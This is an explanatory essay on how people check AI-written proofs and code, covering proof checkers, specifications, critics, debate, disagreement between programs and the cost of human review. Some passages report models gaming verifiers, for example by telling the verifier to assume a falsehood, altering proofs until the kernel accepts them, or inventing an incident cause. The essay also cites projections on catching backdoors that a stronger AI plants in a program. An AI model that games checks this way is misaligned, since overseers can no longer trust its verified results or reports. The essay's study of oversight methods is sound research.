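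The developers have since proved a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche is consistent, which roughly means that it can never accept a proof of a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory is itself free of contradictions. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's programming, even though Claude is far more capable than the kernel.

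Con-leche rechecks Mathlib, Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians turned to con-leche to check it. Con-leche's remaining weak point is the software that converts it into a running program, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another language, Rust, and proved that the two follow the same procedure. The two languages' tools are unlikely to have the same bug.

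Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* still groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends the strictest checks for them.

Checking very large proofs also takes a powerful computer. In Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician who works with Lean describes trying to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and quickly running out of memory. The check took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But a team can rent a machine like that, unlike a verifier more intelligent than the best model.

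### Checking what a proof proves

A kernel can confirm that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody had in mind. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement and its author would soon find out why. The dangerous mistakes are the ones that make a statement easier to prove. If the definition of a finite simple group accidentally ruled out every group, there would be nothing to classify, and the classification would be trivially true.

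To be sure of what Axiom proved, a reader needs to check the definitions that the theorem depends on. According to Xena, these take up about 5,600 lines, many of them defining the 26 exceptional groups on the list. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. The proof is evidence against many possible errors, because if a definition described the wrong group, the real one would normally be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the theorem could still be proved if a definition let in too many groups.

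Reading 5,600 lines is much less work than reading 43.1 million, but the reader has to know both group theory and Lean. The proof checker removes most of the need for expertise, and the rest is needed only for those 5,600 lines.

Readers can also be mistaken about which theorem Lean has checked. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

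Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a model translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved if the Lean statement is right, but the Lean proof gives no assurance about the written argument, which is the part people will read and build on. The same problem arises when a verified program comes with an explanation of how it works, because the proof covers only the program.

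### Proofs about programs

To prove something about a program, its author first states what must be true before it runs (the *precondition*) and what must be true afterwards (the *postcondition*). Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list. It stores the first number, then goes through the rest and replaces the stored number whenever it reaches a larger one. The precondition is that the list isn't empty, and the postcondition is that the stored number is in the list and no number in the list is larger.

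The list could have any length, so nobody can test every case. The author instead supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout. Here it is that the remembered number is one of those seen so far, and none of those is larger. A verifier then has three facts to confirm:

- The invariant is true at the start, when the program has seen only the first number.
- If it is true before the program looks at another number, it is still true afterwards.
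- Once the program has seen the whole list, the invariant implies the postcondition.

Together these cover every possible list without running the program. Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, turns such conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean, the author usually has to guide the proof in more detail.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested how well models can write a program and prove that it meets a given formal specification, a task they call "vericoding". One specification describes the addition of two binary numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. It requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to equal the sum of the two numbers. It doesn't mention carrying digits from one column to the next, so a reader can approve the specification without knowing how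 to write the program.

Nine models had up to five attempts at most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

A team can try all nine models and keep whatever the verifier accepts, because every accepted program meets the specification. With an imperfect judge, extra attempts would let more wrong answers through. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus was harder partly because Rust programs have to handle machine limits, such as how large a stored number can be. They attribute the Lean results to models having trained more on Lean mathematics than on Lean programs.

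The best of those models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, are more than a year old, and models were already improving quickly at this. On an older set of Dafny programs that lacked only the proof hints, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Opus 4.1. But most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, so the results are weak evidence about whether models can verify a whole banking system.

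### When the specification is too weak

Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A verifier would correctly accept a proof that the program meets the specification, even though the program is useless.

The obvious repair is to require the output to be as long as the input. But then the program could turn [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0]. Requiring every output item to come from the input still allows [1, 1, 1]. Even if every input item must also appear in the output, the program could turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2, 2]. The missing condition is that each value must appear equally often in both lists. The full specification is

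- out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j, and
- count(x, out) = count(x, in) for every value x.

A program that meets both conditions can't return the wrong list of numbers, but it could still be very slow, because neither condition limits its running time. If the items are customer records sorted by surname, the specification also needs a rule for ordering customers who share a surname.

Weak specifications are common in practice. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their successful results by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the verifier had accepted a valid proof of something other than what people wanted. Some models also tried to cheat more directly, for example by telling the verifier to assume something false, from which it can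 prove anything. A simple script can search for such commands.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Verified but Vacuous*, when they used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system for writing Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of those had any postcondition. For the rest, Dafny had confirmed basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop, but nothing general about whether the result was right. The model was probably copying the examples in its prompt, which contained no postconditions. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification, though a postcondition written inside the program can also be good.

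Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which requires that link to a specification. Claude Opus 4.7 has to write the specification, the program and the proof from a description in English. The researchers ran VCG ten times on each of 687 programming-competition problems from the VeriContest collection.

| Stage | Programs left |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 6,870 |
| Every part has a proof that Dafny accepts | 1,545 |
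| The program also passes hidden tests | 1,316 |
| The specification also passes VeriContest's checks | 535 |

Of the 1,545 fully verified programs, 229 (14.8%) failed the hidden tests. On a set of simpler problems, the failure rate was 11.5%. Faulty specifications are the likely cause, although some failures may come from converting the programs from Dafny to Rust or from errors in the tests. Even when a program was verified and passed its tests, its specification failed the further checks about 59% of the time (last row), so models are better at writing correct code than at specifying precisely what makes it correct.

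Only 7.8% of attempts passed every stage. VeriContest itself reports a best rate of 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, though the two systems worked under different conditions. Both rates are far below those of models that were given a specification, and harder problems can explain only part of the gap.

VeriContest's check on postconditions is well suited to a weaker verifier. It turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. For the sorting example, the postcondition should accept [1, 2, 3] as the result of sorting [3, 1, 2], and reject [], [0, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 1]. The postcondition "the output is in order" would fail because it accepts all three wrong outputs. Anyone can make wrong outputs by deleting or repeating items in a right one. Like any tests, these examples cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of.

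### What is hard to specify at all

A specification can be precise only about things its author can define. There is no formula for "the page should be easy to use." "No stranger can read a private message" looks more exact, but someone still has to define who counts as a stranger and whether the rule covers guessing a password or reading a backup. A proof applies only to the cases the definition includes.

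Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything outside the program. A function that withdraws money can be proved correct and still pay out twice when two copies run at once, if the specification doesn't cover that case. A program may also depend on another company's service behaving as documented, and nobody can prove that it always will.

Even a modest specification can force an author to handle cases that a tester might never try. In the Cloudflare outage, the routing software crashed because a file grew past a fixed limit. To prove that this software never crashes, its author would have had to show that the file could never grow that large, or write code to handle it if it did. The specification "never crashes" doesn't refer to files, limits or databases, so people can agree on it without understanding the system.

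### Faults that a judge can see for itself

Most code comes without a proof, but a second model, often called a *critic*, can still help by looking for faults. If the critic supplies an input that makes the code fail, the judge can run the code on that input instead of deciding whether the criticism sounds right.

How much the judge needs to know then depends on the failure. Anyone can see a crash, and a computer can confirm that an output breaks a written postcondition. For other failures, the judge has to know the right output for that one input. If a critic misses the rule about centuries and reports that isLeapYear is wrong to return false for 1900, a judge who doesn't know the rule would reject a correct function. Even so, looking up a single year is easier than working out whether the whole function is right.

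*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4. OpenAI trained it partly on code in which contractors had deliberately inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. CriticGPT wrote its criticisms as comments, so a person still had to judge each one.

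False alarms remain a central problem for automated code review. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it had chosen to let the reviewer in its Codex coding tool miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers ignore a reviewer that often wastes their time. Requiring the reviewer to supply an input that makes the code fail changes this trade-off. Suppose a reviewer reports 100 faults, of which 40 are real, and supplies failing inputs for 30 of the real ones. A judge with little expertise can confirm those 30 by running the code on those inputs. The other 10 real faults are mixed in with 60 false alarms, and telling them apart takes someone who understands the code.

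Those 10 may well include the most serious faults. A bug that appears only when two requests arrive at the same instant is hard to reproduce on demand. Some faults have no failing input. For example, code may work today but break when somebody changes another part of the program.

### Debate

In *debate*, two models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with debaters who had read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judge models chose the right answer to questions about the story 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

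The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that really appeared in it. This gave the judge some evidence that neither debater could fake. A failing input provides similar evidence about code. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, compared debate with asking the judge directly. Debate helped on tasks where the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics and coding.

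*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how well such methods would hold up as the gap in ability grows. It measures the gap with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten times as often as it loses. Against a system with that advantage, the weaker side would succeed an estimated 52% of the time in debate, but only 10% of the time when it had to find a backdoor, a hidden way in, that the stronger system had put into a program. These figures are projections from games between older models, but the difference is what one would expect, because in a debate an opposing debater points out the flaw to the judge, whereas someone looking for a backdoor has to find it without that help.

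### Why a critic's silence isn't a proof

A failing input proves that a program is faulty, but a critic that finds no faults hasn't proved the program correct. The critic may have missed a fault or barely looked. AI reviewers can miss a lot even when they investigate at length, as they did with weak tests in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro.

A critic's failure to find problems is more informative if the critic records what it tried. Suppose it runs a program on n random inputs that resemble real use, and there is a way to recognise wrong outputs. The chance of seeing no failure is again (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of such inputs on which the program fails. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After a million runs without a failure, a team can be about 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than three in a million such inputs.

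A service with a million requests a day could still fail up to three times a day. The calculation doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose their inputs at random. It also assumes that something can recognise a wrong output, which was the original problem.

### Programs that disagree

A model can supply several programs that do the same job, and a weaker checker can run them all on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs, at least one must be wrong, and the checker can tell this without knowing the right answer.

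Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a measurement. A model's *incoherence* on a task, I, is the probability that two of its programs, generated independently, give different outputs on a random input. Its error, E, is the probability that one of its programs gives a wrong output. Two programs can disagree only if the first is wrong or the second is, and each of these has probability E, so

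I ≤ 2E

If a model's programs disagree on 10% of inputs, they must be wrong on at least 5% of them on average. When every program is right, they all agree, so the method raises no false alarms.

That guarantee assumes that each input has only one correct output. Two correct programs that sort customers by surname might put two customers named Smith in different orders, and the method would count this as an error. The disagreement may still be useful, because it shows that the instructions don't specify how to order customers with the same surname.

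The researchers tested 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. For each task, a model wrote ten programs, which ran on about 1,000 inputs. Checking whether the programs' outputs disagreed, which requires no stored answers, caught 69% of the MBPP tasks where some program gave a wrong output and 66% of such tasks on HumanEval.

It missed the other third because all ten programs gave the same wrong outputs. On MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, they were still wrong on 19% of inputs on average, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, the figure was 5%, compared with about 11% over all tasks. Agreement is some evidence that the programs are right, but it is weak on MBPP. Some task descriptions may also be ambiguous, leading a model to consistently choose a reasonable reading that differs from the official one.

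The method detects a model's uncertainty, so it misses mistakes the model makes consistently. Suppose a model forgets the leap-year rule about centuries in 30% of the programs it writes. The chance that ten programs all treat 1900 the same way is 0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰, or about 3%, so the mistake will almost certainly show up if 1900 is among the inputs. If the model forgets the rule 95% of the time, all ten programs agree about 60% of the time, and if it always forgets, they always agree.

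Writing more programs helps, though with diminishing returns. These are the detection rates for GPT-4o:

| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Using 50 programs instead of 10 raised the cost of the MBPP test from about $9 to $44. It was cheaper to raise the setting that controls the randomness of the model's output from 0.2 to 1, which increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 increased detection only from 68% to 74%. Programs from different models might disagree more often, but models from different companies also share many mistakes.

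All these tasks are small functions with clear inputs and outputs. Comparing ten versions of an online shop would be much harder, because they might store their data differently or produce pages that differ in harmless ways. The models were also older. A newer model may make fewer careless mistakes, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes may be ones it repeats across versions, which this method can't detect.

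When programs disagree on an input, the reviewer has a much smaller question to answer than whether a whole program is correct. If seven programs return true for 1900 and three return false, the reviewer only has to look up whether 1900 was a leap year, which someone who couldn't have written any of the programs can do. The disagreement alone doesn't show which programs are wrong, since the majority may be mistaken.

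## What does checking demand of the engineers who do it?

Code rarely comes with a proof that it is correct or an input that makes it fail, so engineers still check much of it by reading, which takes time and leaves some errors unnoticed.

### The time that review takes

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR in which sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

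The developers probably spent part of the extra time checking the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects well enough to work quickly alone, so AI could help them less than it could help a newcomer.

Those tools are now old. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect. METR thinks the true saving is larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The developers' misjudgement in the first trial still suggests that a team can't find out by asking its engineers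 how long checking takes.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used company records to compare 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review, but the firms didn't clearly finish more work. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

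*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives figures from a November update of the same study, which covers 655 firms. The time from submitting a change to approval rose by 56.1%, and the time reviewers spent actively reviewing it rose by 58.5%. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had argued earlier that week that most teams approve AI-written code without properly reviewing it, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. However, bug reports don't measure outages, and firms that pay to have their engineering analysed may be more careful than most.

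Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that the gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing software. They estimated how easily AI can replace human effort, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution, and got a low figure of 0.25. Suppose for simplicity that the AI's contribution, A, and human effort, H, carry equal weight. Output is then

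Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited A raises it by only 26% unless people do more too.

### Mistakes that reviewers accept

An engineer who can't read a whole program might check a postcondition instead, since it is much shorter. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well people do this by showing 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a model-written postcondition, and asking whether the postcondition was correct. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases.

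In one example, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The model's postcondition requires that if the function returns true, the list must contain two numbers with different values that are closer than the threshold. This contains an error that is easy to miss. In the list [5, 5], the two numbers are as close as they can be, but the postcondition doesn't count them because their values are the same. It also checks nothing when the function returns false.

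When Kaufman and colleagues asked 10 developers to think aloud, the developers often compared the postcondition with the function's description clause by clause. In this example, each clause seems to match something in the description, so a developer checking this way would probably find nothing wrong.

These results can go into the formula for how likely an accepted answer is to be right. If a model is right 70% of the time, and reviewers accept 74% of its right answers and 51% of its wrong ones, then 77% of the accepted answers are right, only seven percentage points more than without review. Engineers who know the code and can run it should do better. But the postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a newer model's mistakes may be rarer but harder to spot.

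### How explanations and labels sway reviewers

Kaufman and colleagues also showed programmers some of the postconditions with an explanatory comment written by a model. The comments didn't improve accuracy overall. Programmers judged less accurately when the comment was poor than when it was good, and they were more confident with a poor comment than with none (4.25 out of 5 versus 3.99).

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 320 members of the public, who were asked to predict, for example, whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw the student's details and GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, whether the prediction was right or wrong, and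 their accuracy didn't improve.

An explanation doesn't help a verifier if it raises the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers equally. If it raised both rates by ten percentage points among the programmers, the share of accepted answers that are right would fall slightly, from 77% to 76%.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants placed more trust in an AI reviewer that explained more, but those who trusted it more were no more likely to follow its recommendation. Warnings may not change behaviour much either. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT set up to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure way to protect passwords, and warnings didn't stop them from relying on it too much.

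Reviewers also react to who they think wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code that people had written. The practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at passages labelled as written by a language model, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The study didn't measure whether the extra time helped reviewers find faults.

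For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for a security flaw. The participants preferred fixes that made clear how they removed the flaw. After each choice, the researchers told them that a person had written one fix and a model the other, though models had written both. Most ignored this, but some switched to the fix they now thought a person had written. Rejecting code because of its label is no better a check than accepting it because of a fluent explanation.

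### Where the next experts come from

Experts learn to recognise bad diagnoses by making diagnoses. In *Looming Liability Machines (LLMs)* (2024), Murat Demirbas, a computer scientist who had worked at Amazon's cloud business, worried that companies would use models for root-cause analysis and stop hiring and training engineers to do it. After some early successes, they might also build automation on top of the models' conclusions. When that automation failed, nobody would understand it well enough to find out why.

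Demirbas also thinks the investigation is worth more than the cause it identifies, because engineers discover other weaknesses along the way. For example, an engineer who upgrades old software by hand may notice that the upgrade opens a security hole in certain programs.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial to test how using AI affects what programmers learn. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill engineers need most when they check AI's work. The group with AI wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

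Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. They also watched recordings of the people who had AI and sorted them by how they used it:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
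| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People in the lower half of the table learned about as much as those without AI, or more. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

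*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial with a similar result in high-school mathematics. Among about a thousand students, those with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than those without AI on practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. This evidence is weaker because the people who asked may have been worse at puzzles to begin with.

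There is also good evidence that AI can teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them but didn't do the task for them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures, which is a large effect.

*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 54 beginner programmers used the same model in one of three ways: as an ordinary assistant, as a teacher, or within AI Cosmos, a workbench where they wrote, ran and debugged their own code. Both weaker and stronger beginners learned the most with AI Cosmos. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether AI Cosmos is better than ordinary practice.

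*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and concluded that AI harms skill when it replaces practice and may speed up learning when it supplements practice. The study was observational, but its conclusion fits the trial results.

Another argument for these tools is that they free experts for harder work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI to do work that had been beyond their reach. This is plausible, but they were judging their own progress, and METR's volunteers couldn't even tell whether AI had saved them time.

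So Demirbas was probably right to worry about novices who hand the whole task to a model, but the evidence probably doesn't support a broader fear that any use of AI erodes expertise. None of these studies followed engineers who diagnose incidents, and those engineers may need years to learn how a particular system fails. A careful company could have trainees write down their own diagnosis before they see the model's.

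### When a check is worth its cost

Since expert time is scarce, a team has to decide what to check. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the share of errors that the check catches, L the cost of an error that gets through, and C the cost of the check. The check pays for itself when

p × d × L > C

Suppose a service is down and a model attributes the outage to the latest release, with a 30% chance of being wrong. If the engineers roll back the release and the model is wrong, they lose 10 minutes, restore the release and try something else. At $100 per minute of outage, the mistake costs $1,000. Checking the diagnosis first would keep the service down for 15 minutes, which costs $1,500.

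An engineer who catches half of all wrong diagnoses would save an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $150. One who catches all of them would save $300. Both amounts are far below $1,500, so the team should roll back immediately, however good its engineers are at catching wrong diagnoses.

Now suppose a model writes a database migration, a program that converts customers' records to a new format and then deletes the originals. The migration has a 2% chance of containing an error that destroys records, and such an error would cost $2 million. A day's review costs $1,000. A reviewer who catches half of such errors saves $20,000 on average (0.02 × 0.5 × $2,000,000). The review would be worth paying for even if the reviewer caught only 3% of them.

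False alarms add to the cost of a check. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers wrongly rejected 26% of good postconditions. If a reviewer rejects good migrations at the same rate and each rejection wastes another $1,000, that adds about $255 per review on average, but the review is still clearly worthwhile.

But the review leaves a lot of risk. The average loss that remains is p × (1 − d) × L, or $20,000 if the reviewer catches half the errors. The team could look for a better reviewer, or it could change the migration so that it keeps the original records for a few months. Suppose an error would then cost $5,000 to repair:

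| Precaution | Average loss that remains |
|---|---|
| None | $40,000 |
| A reviewer who catches 50% of errors | $20,000 |
| A reviewer who catches 95% of errors | $2,000 |
| No reviewer, but the team keeps the original records | $100 |

Keeping the records is a better choice than hiring the excellent reviewer, even if storing them costs $500. The reviewer only makes an error less likely to get through, while keeping the records reduces the damage from every error, including those no reviewer would have noticed. Keeping records also takes much less expertise.

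This works only if someone notices the error before the team deletes the originals, and if the team can restore them. Engineers can test the restore by practising on a copy. The team also has to be able to keep the changes customers have made to records since the migration.

Some harm can't be undone, such as showing one customer's private messages to another. When a rollback could corrupt data the new release has saved, the engineers should treat it like the migration.

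### How organisations divide the work now

Woodruff reports estimates from Chen and Stratton's update that, after firms adopted agents, the labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and the labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Although 79.1% of the firms have AI review tools, people still do most of the reviewing. One engineer told the researchers that AI-written changes had caused outages at their company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve all such code.

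Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind by then, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure covers more than review, since a person may also have set the direction or written part of the code.

Open-source projects leave more of the checking to machines. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of changes submitted by coding agents have no record of human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' changes had some recorded review, but more than half of those were reviewed only by other AI agents. Maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment, so these figures probably understate human checking.

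Reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code, according to an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Research cited in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that projects accepted most changes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but nearly half only after a person had revised them.

There is less evidence on how engineers and models should divide the work of handling incidents. InfoQ's *Report Finds LLMs Not Yet Ready to Replace SREs in Incident Management* describes a 2025 test by the database company ClickHouse. ClickHouse recommended that models summarise logs, suggest a plan of investigation and draft reports while engineers stay in control. One model in the test had invented a cause and then tried to prove it. Today's models are much better, but an engineer who treats a well-written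 draft as a finished diagnosis still risks accepting an invented cause.

Martin Monperrus, who studies software engineering, thinks human review can't last. A model can write in seconds what takes a developer a day, so he expects reviewers to burn out and start approving everything. He argues that AI should do the checking too. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data haven't reached that point, since their reviewers are taking longer and bug reports haven't risen. But the pressure to speed up review is strong. According to Woodruff, the study's model predicts that software output will grow by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding.

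Hiring more reviewers may not be enough. In the same data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with an expected 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. Many of them presumably know the code because they wrote some of it, so engineers who now spend their time reviewing will have to learn the next system some other way.
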